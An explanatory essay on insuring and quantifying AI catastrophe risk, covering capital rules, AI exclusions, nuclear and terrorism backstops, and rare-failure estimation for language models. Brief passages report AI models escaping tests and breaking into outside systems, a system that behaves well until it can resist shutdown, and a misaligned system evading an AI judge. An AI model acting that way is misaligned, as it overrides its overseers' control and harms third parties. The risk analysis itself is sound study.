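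A revision of Solvency II applies from 30 January 2027. It keeps the 99.5 percent standard but changes many of the inputs, often in ways that let insurers hold less capital. For example, the law firm Ashurst notes that the correlation between two investment risks drops from 0.5 to 0.25. One is the risk that interest rates fall, and the other is the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand a larger premium from risky borrowers. An insurer that must hold 100 for each risk alone would need 158 for the two together instead of 173, about 9 percent less.

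EIOPA found that the largest falls in interest rates hadn't coincided with the largest rises in those premiums. This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation because it concerns extreme movements. But there have been few extreme movements, and the 2008 crisis showed that new connections can appear without warning.

The European Commission also had an economic motive. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), it says that the current rules protect customers well but can be too conservative, and that it wants to remove "unjustified layers of prudence" so that insurers can invest more in the European economy. *Private Capital Giants Target €80 Billion From EU's Insurance Regulatory Revamp* (Kehnscherper, Schwartzkopff and Duarte, 2026) reports that private investment firms hope to attract as much as €80 billion of insurers' money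 because the revision cuts capital charges on some bundled loans, though memories of the mortgage securities of 2008 still make regulators and insurers cautious. A limit on AI risk could face similar pressure, and a government could loosen it in the same way, by changing the estimates without changing the official probability.

Some of the changes are stricter. The formula will allow for interest rates below zero, and the Commission has updated the figures for natural disasters to reflect climate change. Insurers will also need procedures to avoid relying too heavily on past data for risks affected by climate change. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) describes another new duty, which requires insurers to consider whether their own activities could put the whole financial system at risk. This begins to address the gap left by checking 200 insurers one at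 a time, but it sets no numerical limit on how many may fail together.

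## Will insurers carry AI catastrophe risk?

Capital rules set how much an insurer must hold against the risks it accepts, but they don't require it to accept any particular risk. In late 2026, new AI-specific policies pay at most about $50 million per customer, a twentieth of the property damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. Insurers also cover a lot of AI risk unintentionally, and many are preparing to stop.

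### What insurers cover now

Most AI cover is *silent*, which means that a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. If a shop's general liability policy pays for injuries to customers, it will probably pay when the shop's AI system causes the injury, although the insurer never asked about AI or charged for it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and gains if businesses come to distrust their older policies.)

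Silent cover leaves customers unsure which losses are insured. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider, but Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL didn't say which policy would pay for each. It is also unclear whether cyber policies would cover an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of these policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, in which case they might not pay for what a rogue agent does.

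Insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI to policies that previously didn't mention it. Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which since January 2026 has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest one, which removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. Injury and property damage are the harms that California counts as catastrophic, so a company with this exclusion has no general liability cover for most of the disasters discussed here. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI.

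More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. (The paper recommends licensed AI auditors, and its funder, Fathom, is a non-profit that promotes them.) State regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG says it has no current plan to use its own. The research organisation RAND read insurers' filings and found that most still took no position on AI, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). But the trend is towards exclusion, and in July ISO confirmed that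 it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents.

There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers AI errors up to $25 million, and AIUC covers up to $50 million if the customer's agent passes an audit. Leung and colleagues compared 26 policies and exclusions with 55 AI threats and found no product that covers the combined losses when one model's failure affects many customers at once. They worked from marketing material, so the actual cover may be narrower. Even Trout and colleagues, who want this market to grow, advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now.

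AI developers have little insurance against these risks. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement cost five times as much, $1.5 billion. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls it the largest in history. Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Under that limit, a firm that pays $100,000 a year and suffers $10 million of damage could recover at most 1 percent of it.

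### Which tests of insurability fail?

In November 2026 the insurance broker Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). A year earlier, Aon's Kevin Kalinich had said that insurers can survive one customer's very large loss, but not a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

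Insurers judge new risks by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Leung and colleagues condense these criteria into six tests and apply them to the failure of a widely used model.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Pass | Customers can't choose when a model fails |
| Insurers can estimate their chance and size | Partial | Providers publish reports on past failures, but there are few to learn from |
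| Losses are independent | Fail | Every customer of the failed model is affected at once |
| The largest loss has a limit | Fail | The number of customers is large and growing |
| Buyers can afford an adequate premium | Fail | The premium has to pay for the capital behind a huge joint loss |
| Insured customers can't cause or worsen the loss | Pass | They don't control the provider |

Cover for AI catastrophes becomes unaffordable because the losses are not independent. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each buy $10 million of cover, and that each has a 1 percent chance of a total loss this year. The average loss is $100,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, about 127 or fewer businesses will have a loss in all but one year in 200, so the insurer needs $1.27 billion to meet the usual capital standard. If a shared flaw causes a loss at every business or at none, the insurer needs $100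 billion. If investors want an average return of 8 percent on the capital they put up, the premium for the same cover is about $102,000 with independent losses and about $830,000 with the shared flaw.

Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, and insurers cover them. Leung and colleagues argue that storms differ because they come from outside the economy and do damage in proportion to something measurable, such as wind speed, whereas a faulty model update has no obvious equivalent measure. An insurer can also balance policies in Florida against policies in Japan because no hurricane strikes both, but a single model flaw can cause losses in both places.

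Two of the verdicts need qualifying. First, a policy limit still caps the insurer's share of the loss. Second, AI catastrophe risk passes the last test only when the insured is a customer of the model provider. If the provider buys the insurance, it controls the risk, and being insured could make it less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*.

Generative AI in general does badly on Berliner's criteria too. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published an assessment by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. According to CSIS's summary, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria. One failure is the size of the largest possible loss, and another is that customers know far more about their AI use than insurers do. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. When insurers can't tell careful customers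 from careless ones, they have to charge both the same price. The careful ones then drop out, leaving the insurer with the worst risks.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability are exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and better data on ordinary claims wouldn't stop deployments that share a model from failing together.

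### What the loss records contain

The insurer Allianz found that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that it isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz's explanation, reported in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026), is that most insurers record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability, so nobody can count them.

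Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI, the customers most insurers need to price, barely appear. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* counts far more lawsuits, with over 700 in the US over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an AI lawsuit. About 10 percent of the 700-plus lawsuits were for "personal injury", which mostly meant privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical harm.

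Court records are weakest on failures of AI systems, which are what a catastrophe insurer most needs data on. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares a database of AI incidents with US federal court opinions. About 26 percent of the incidents were failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Some of those cases may have settled or gone to state courts, so a search of federal opinions would miss them.

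Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that matched insurance products with 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but drift accounted for none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent kind of incident. Drift may not be newsworthy enough to be reported, but it is also easy to measure and write into a contract, which is probably why insurers favor it.

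The AI losses that CSIS cites come from different kinds of failure, so their range can't be used to estimate how heavy the tail is for any single kind. CSIS stresses how widely the losses vary, from 812 Canadian dollars for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised to $1.5 billion for Anthropic in a copyright case. It wrongly attributes them to the same underlying failure, a system that confidently generates false content. The Anthropic case was about copyright, and another example, a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes.

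### Who could pay for the largest losses?

Trout and colleagues propose covering extreme losses in layers, with ordinary insurers at the bottom and the government at the top.

One middle layer would be a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure one another, set safety standards for members and jointly pay for safety research that none would fund alone. It would be modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. But an AI mutual would have few members. If five developers each committed $4 billion, it would have $20 billion, enough to cover a fifth of the $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues use as an example. A disaster might also frighten customers away from all five developers just when the developers had to pay the mutual.

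*Catastrophe bonds* could bring in other investors. Investors place money in a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays the insurer and the investors lose some or all of their money. The cover is expensive because the whole sum has to sit in the trust, and it makes up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market. A hurricane bond can pay out at a certain wind speed, but Leung and colleagues note that AI has no accepted measurement that would closely match insurers' losses. Whether a provider withdraws a model, for example, is a poor guide to losses, because it might withdraw one for a week without costing anyone much, or leave a harmful one running for months.

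Some economists hope to infer investors' estimates of the risk from the price of such bonds. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work, because developers know much more than investors do. The price would also reflect almost none of the risk of extinction, since nobody would be alive to receive the payout or bear the loss.

Lawmakers could also change the liability rules. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Under shared residual liability, if a catastrophe bankrupts the developer responsible, the other developers pay what remains. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another, but unless they had some power to inspect rivals or keep them out of the market, careful companies would have to cover damages caused by reckless ones.

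Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to create one. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one now but not authorise it until better loss data are available.

### Two American backstops

The main model for an AI backstop is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power on their own. Congress has extended it to 2065. It works in three steps:

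1. The operator of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large US reactors share the excess, wherever the accident happened. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this adds up to roughly $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion.)
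3. Beyond about $15.5 billion, the law caps the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed, but there is no fund waiting to pay it.

At $25 million a year, the second layer would take more than six years to pay in full. No accident has ever reached it. Trout and colleagues say the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue, but one would expect that of any insurance against a disaster that hasn't happened. In the nuclear study by Wheatley and colleagues, the worst accident near New York could cost tens of trillions of dollars, and $15.5 billion would cover less than 0.2 percent of that.

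Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 because insurers pulled back from covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The terms in the table date from its renewal in 2019.

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Private insurers, up to $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered |
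| Pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $15 billion | The government pays 80% and insurers 20% |
| Limit | About $15.5 billion, then Congress decides | $100 billion a year |
| Industry that shares the cost | The one that creates the risk | Insurers, and later their customers through surcharges |

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop, and Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy that may have encouraged moral hazard. Moral hazard is a more serious concern for AI, because a developer can delay a release or test it for longer, while the owner of an office tower can do little about terrorists. Price-Anderson is the better model because the industry pays a large sum before the taxpayer does. AIUC has sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

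The US approach to nuclear risk would be hard to copy exactly for AI. As CSIS points out, the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses have built AI into millions of processes. Officials can easily tell which reactor melted down, but it could take years of litigation to decide whether thousands of losses came from one model, so the law would have to define a qualifying event in advance.

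### Does insurance make industries safer?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a financial reason to prevent accidents. They note that American workplace injury rates fell 50 percent between 1926 and 1945, while insurers were sending inspectors into factories, and that insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. But technology and the law were also changing in those periods, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurance.

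Nuclear power is the closest example to AI catastrophe, but the evidence from it is ambiguous. Price-Anderson had been in force for more than 20 years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Wheatley and colleagues found that after the accident, typical accidents became cheaper while the tail became heavier. Either tighter regulation or peer pressure among operators could explain the cheaper accidents. The data cover plants in many countries, so we can't attribute the heavier tail to American insurance, but the pattern is a warning. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $500 billion one, so it has good reason to make accidents rarer but almost none to reduce damage beyond that limit.

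The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical of "regulation by insurance" in general. They argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer, partly because of competition. An insurer that pays to discover a useful precaution can't easily stop its rivals from recommending it too, and one that insists on expensive precautions may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

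The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. Insurers also set a bad precedent in finance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before 2008 insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments they didn't understand, which made those investments more attractive to buyers.

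The cyber insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems, and the guarantors of mortgage investments couldn't see what those investments contained. Nuclear operators are easier to inspect, and they share the cost of one another's accidents. Insurance for AI developers might therefore improve safety if insurers had deep access to the models and a lot of money at stake, but today they have neither.

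Insurers might improve AI safety by refusing to provide cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that if AI is too risky to insure, the industry has a clear incentive to develop better safety standards. This incentive could influence a hospital or bank that won't operate without cover, but it has done little to restrain the leading developers, which have kept operating with insurance that is tiny compared with their potential liabilities.

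### Losses a developer can't pay

Liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion might have a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm to the public would be $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the risk costs it an average of $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth it to the public, but paying for it would leave the developer $150 million a year worse off on average.

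Compulsory insurance could close this gap. A premium for the full $1 trillion would be at least $1 billion a year, and the developer would save all of it by installing the safeguard. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory cover like that required of nuclear operators. But OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is 0.03 percent of $1 trillion, and no private market could supply the rest. A government could, but it would have to set the premium without competitors' prices to guide it.

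Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes that courts charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay while it still exists and its victims are still alive to sue. Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an average loss of $1 billion. It also has a 10 percent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer faces an average penalty of $1 billion, equal to the average loss from the disaster.

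The proposal has serious difficulties. A court would have to estimate both probabilities, and if near misses were ten times rarer, the penalty would have to be $100 billion, which might again be more than the developer could pay. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, and here they would be a thousand times that compensation. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide their near misses. CSIS instead recommends a confidential database modelled on aviation's, which protects people who report near misses from some penalties. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by protecting companies that report near misses promptly and punishing those that conceal them, but the more protection they gave, the less a developer would pay for a near miss.

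Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they suggest that insuring smaller, correlated risks may help to control it. An insurer that pays for small accidents in which agents exceed their authority might require better monitoring, which might also catch an attempt to take over. This only helps with dangers that give some warning. If a system behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to resist shutdown, it would generate no claims before then, and the insurer would probably charge its developer a lower premium.

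## Can the chance of a rare AI catastrophe be measured?

Insurers' loss records contain no AI catastrophe, so an estimate of the risk has to come from other evidence. The most direct method is to run a system many times and count the failures. Even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the risk.

If each of n independent trials has a small chance p of failure, the chance that they all succeed is about exp(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing with that confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

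Even a system that meets the target can easily fail the test. One with a true risk of 1 in 3 million has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in three million trials. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system would need a true risk of about 1 in 58 million.

AI developers usually run far fewer trials than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini produced no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

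For a yearly risk, one trial is one deployment running for a year. In the earlier example, a yearly risk of about 1 in a million for each of 10,000 deployments would keep the total near 1 percent. Confirming from their own safety record that the deployments meet that limit would take 300 years. For a million deployments, each with a limit of 1 in 100 billion, it would take 300,000 years.

Even these figures assume independent trials, so they don't cover a dormant flaw that every copy of a model shares. To show that fewer than one release in 1,000 has such a flaw, we would need about 3,000 releases that we could confirm were free of it.

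### Testing software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

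The drop in a program's failure rate as developers fix bugs is a poor guide to how soon it will be safe enough, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before and so takes longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent by removing bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who patches an AI model whenever testers find a harmful behaviour has the same problem, because the behaviours that remain are the ones testers are least likely to see.

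Testing is more practical when a system acts rarely but engineers can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that decides once a day whether to open a dam's gates might qualify. But testers must also judge whether each decision was right, which can take much longer than making it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

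### How much does survival prove?

A long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the rule of thumb that a system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing.

One way to get this result is to start with a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After n safe trials, the chance that the next m are all safe is

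(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n trials without an event, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of at least one in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is just under one half unless n is small. If we treat each year as a trial, ten years without an AI catastrophe would leave an 8 percent chance of one in the next year and a 48 percent chance of at least one in the next ten.

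Those figures seem too pessimistic, partly because the prior starts with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year. Someone might instead begin 90 percent sure that the yearly risk is zero, and apply the uniform prior only to the remaining 10 percent. After the same ten safe years, they would put the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten at about 0.5 percent. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, since the record is identical.

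Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the known reliability of a program's parts. They concluded that this lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough to solve the problem.

The risk of extinction is even harder to measure, because anyone alive to examine humanity's record will find no extinction in it, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate such risks. Their argument is disputed, because a low risk makes it more likely that someone survives to examine the record.

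### Estimating rare outputs from small samples

Language models have an advantage over physical machines as test subjects because researchers with access to a model's internals can compute the probability of each word it might produce next. Even a run that ends safely therefore gives them information about how close it came to ending badly.

Wu and Hilton studied this problem, which they call low probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used tiny models with one to four layers and chose outputs that appeared for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running the models on more than four billion inputs, then tried to estimate the same rates with about 65,000 runs, too few to expect the output to appear even once.

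Their more successful approach was *importance sampling*, in which researchers make a failure more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. Suppose a failure normally happens in one run in a million, and a change to the inputs makes it happen in one run in ten. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 100 failures appear in 1,000 runs, they add up to 0.001 failures, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

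Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to a model's internal activity during ordinary runs and extrapolating to the extremes. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. They remain interested in it because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure, and the search could miss the obscure trigger of a hidden flaw.

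Several groups extended this work in 2026, mostly by making the model less safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Yang, Mittal and colleagues retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Reichherzer and colleagues compared a model before and after safety training, exaggerated the difference in the unsafe direction until failures were common, and extrapolated back. Liu, Didier and colleagues left the model unchanged and devoted more of their runs to partly written answers that seemed likely to end in failure (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

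| Study | Event | Rarest rates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers | About 1 in 10,000 | Matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Failures that fine-tuning had made rare, such as insecure code | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen words appearing in short texts | About 1 in a billion | For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15 |

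The rarest events in the table are the least like a catastrophe. To check an estimate, researchers need to know the true rate, and measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10 percent by direct sampling takes around 100 billion runs. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing events whose probability they could calculate another way, such as the appearance of a particular word. Researchers can't do that for an event like an agent deleting a hospital's records.

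Importance sampling can also entirely miss one of the ways a model fails. If a model can fail in two ways and the altered copy displays only one, the estimate will be too low but may still look stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a similar problem in longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and the altered model didn't always reproduce them all.

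Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimation method depends on which errors matter most. Their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps, often did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. A risk budget should probably also favor overestimates, since a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

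### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The importance-sampling studies of 2026 mostly estimate the risk from one query at a time, but a developer also needs to know how dangerous the worst of millions of untried queries will be. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, then computed each request's chance of drawing a particular harmful answer from several versions of Claude. They fitted a line to the ten highest chances in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and extended it to predict the highest chance among as many as 90,000 requests.

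The forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the chance in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to the whole sample.

These results are encouraging for modest extrapolations, but the deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

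### From a bad output to a catastrophe

A model's explanation of how to make a toxin leads to deaths only if someone wants to use the toxin, obtains the materials, makes it correctly and releases it without being stopped. Analysts can try to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates together.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps such steps for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin sets a much higher threshold for a catastrophe than California's 50 people, giving several million deaths as an example. The maps show where someone could intervene, but Chin does not try to assign probabilities to them.

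The French non-profit SaferAI estimated the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of cyberattacks, each broken into steps. For each model, human experts and language models simulating experts used AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. SaferAI then combined these estimates by simulation, so that the result reflects the uncertainty in each one.

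That uncertainty grows quickly when the factors are multiplied. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a factor of nine is more typical. One unknown factor can make the product unknown. Planners of Mars missions had this problem with the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars.

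Cyberattacks are a favourable case because ordinary ones happen constantly, so analysts can check at least some of their assumptions. They have far fewer biological attacks to check against, and no case of AI permanently escaping human control. Even if every number in SaferAI's nine models were exactly right, the total would leave out the risk from any kind of attack the models don't cover.

### How far apart are the experts?

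Experts can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events, estimated the probabilities of disasters by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

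| Median estimate by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants spent months discussing their reasons, but the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. The superforecasters' track record is a point in their favour, although nobody has a track record of predicting events like these.

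The experts' 12 percent, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 600, and the superforecasters' 2.1 percent is about 1 in 3,600. If a regulator allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, AI would already be over the limit by the experts' estimate and well within it by the superforecasters'. Both estimates are group medians, so individual participants disagreed by even more.

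### Why a careful estimate can still be wrong

When a developer releases a new model, the old model's safety record no longer applies directly, so the count of failure-free trials has to start again. *CENTRY*, the statistical method for tracking one system's risk as it runs, is meant to handle such changes by continually updating its estimates. But it infers risk from the system's behaviour rather than observing it directly, and someone still has to specify how harmful each outcome would be.

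Attackers create a different problem because they don't choose their queries at random. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a 1-in-200-billion chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, which asked for ways to "belittle someone", the chance was about 1 in 670. Direct sampling could detect a risk of that size but not the far smaller risk from the original question, and someone who tested only the original would have thought the model almost perfectly safe.

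Real use also includes situations that tests leave out. Suppose one use in 10,000 is of a kind no one has tested, and the risk in those cases is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, even if the developer runs a trillion tests of everything else. Tests can also miss failures that occur during testing. Angell and colleagues use an AI judge to detect harmful answers, and they warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully without the judge detecting it.

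Finally, the analysis itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the reported risk is tiny. The overall chance of catastrophe is

P(analysis is sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(analysis is flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an analysis estimates the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is actually 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. As with the insurer's flawed model in the earlier example, more precise calculations would barely help. A mistake can also make an estimate too high, but a one-in-a-billion estimate has much more room for error above it than below.

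Even excellent scientists with strong reasons to be careful make such mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, as one example. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

A second team can lower this floor by checking the work, but shared causes of error, such as the same textbook assumption, limit the benefit, as they do for backup pumps. A claim that a powerful agent has a 1-in-100-billion chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore hard to believe, however careful the calculation. The same claim is easier to believe about a shoe shop's chatbot that can only answer questions about shoes, mostly because its access is limited.

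### Learning from near misses

In a near miss, some safeguards against a catastrophe fail and others hold. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so analysts have more of them to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long counted near misses at reactors. For each serious event, its analysts estimate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least about one in a million.

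Similar events have begun to happen with AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

Counting near misses isn't enough by itself to measure the chance of a catastrophe. If there are 20 near misses in a year and none becomes a catastrophe, then by the rule of three, the chance of a near miss becoming one could still be as high as 15 percent. Multiplying that by 20 gives an upper limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit we would get from a year without a catastrophe if nobody had counted the near misses.

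A count of near misses becomes useful when analysts also know how reliable the remaining safeguard is. If engineers test that safeguard 3,000 times without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000. With 20 near misses a year, the expected number of catastrophes is then below 0.02 a year. Without the tests, it would take 150 years with no catastrophe to show the same thing. The tests have to reproduce the conditions of a real near miss, because whatever defeated the first safeguards may have weakened the last one too.

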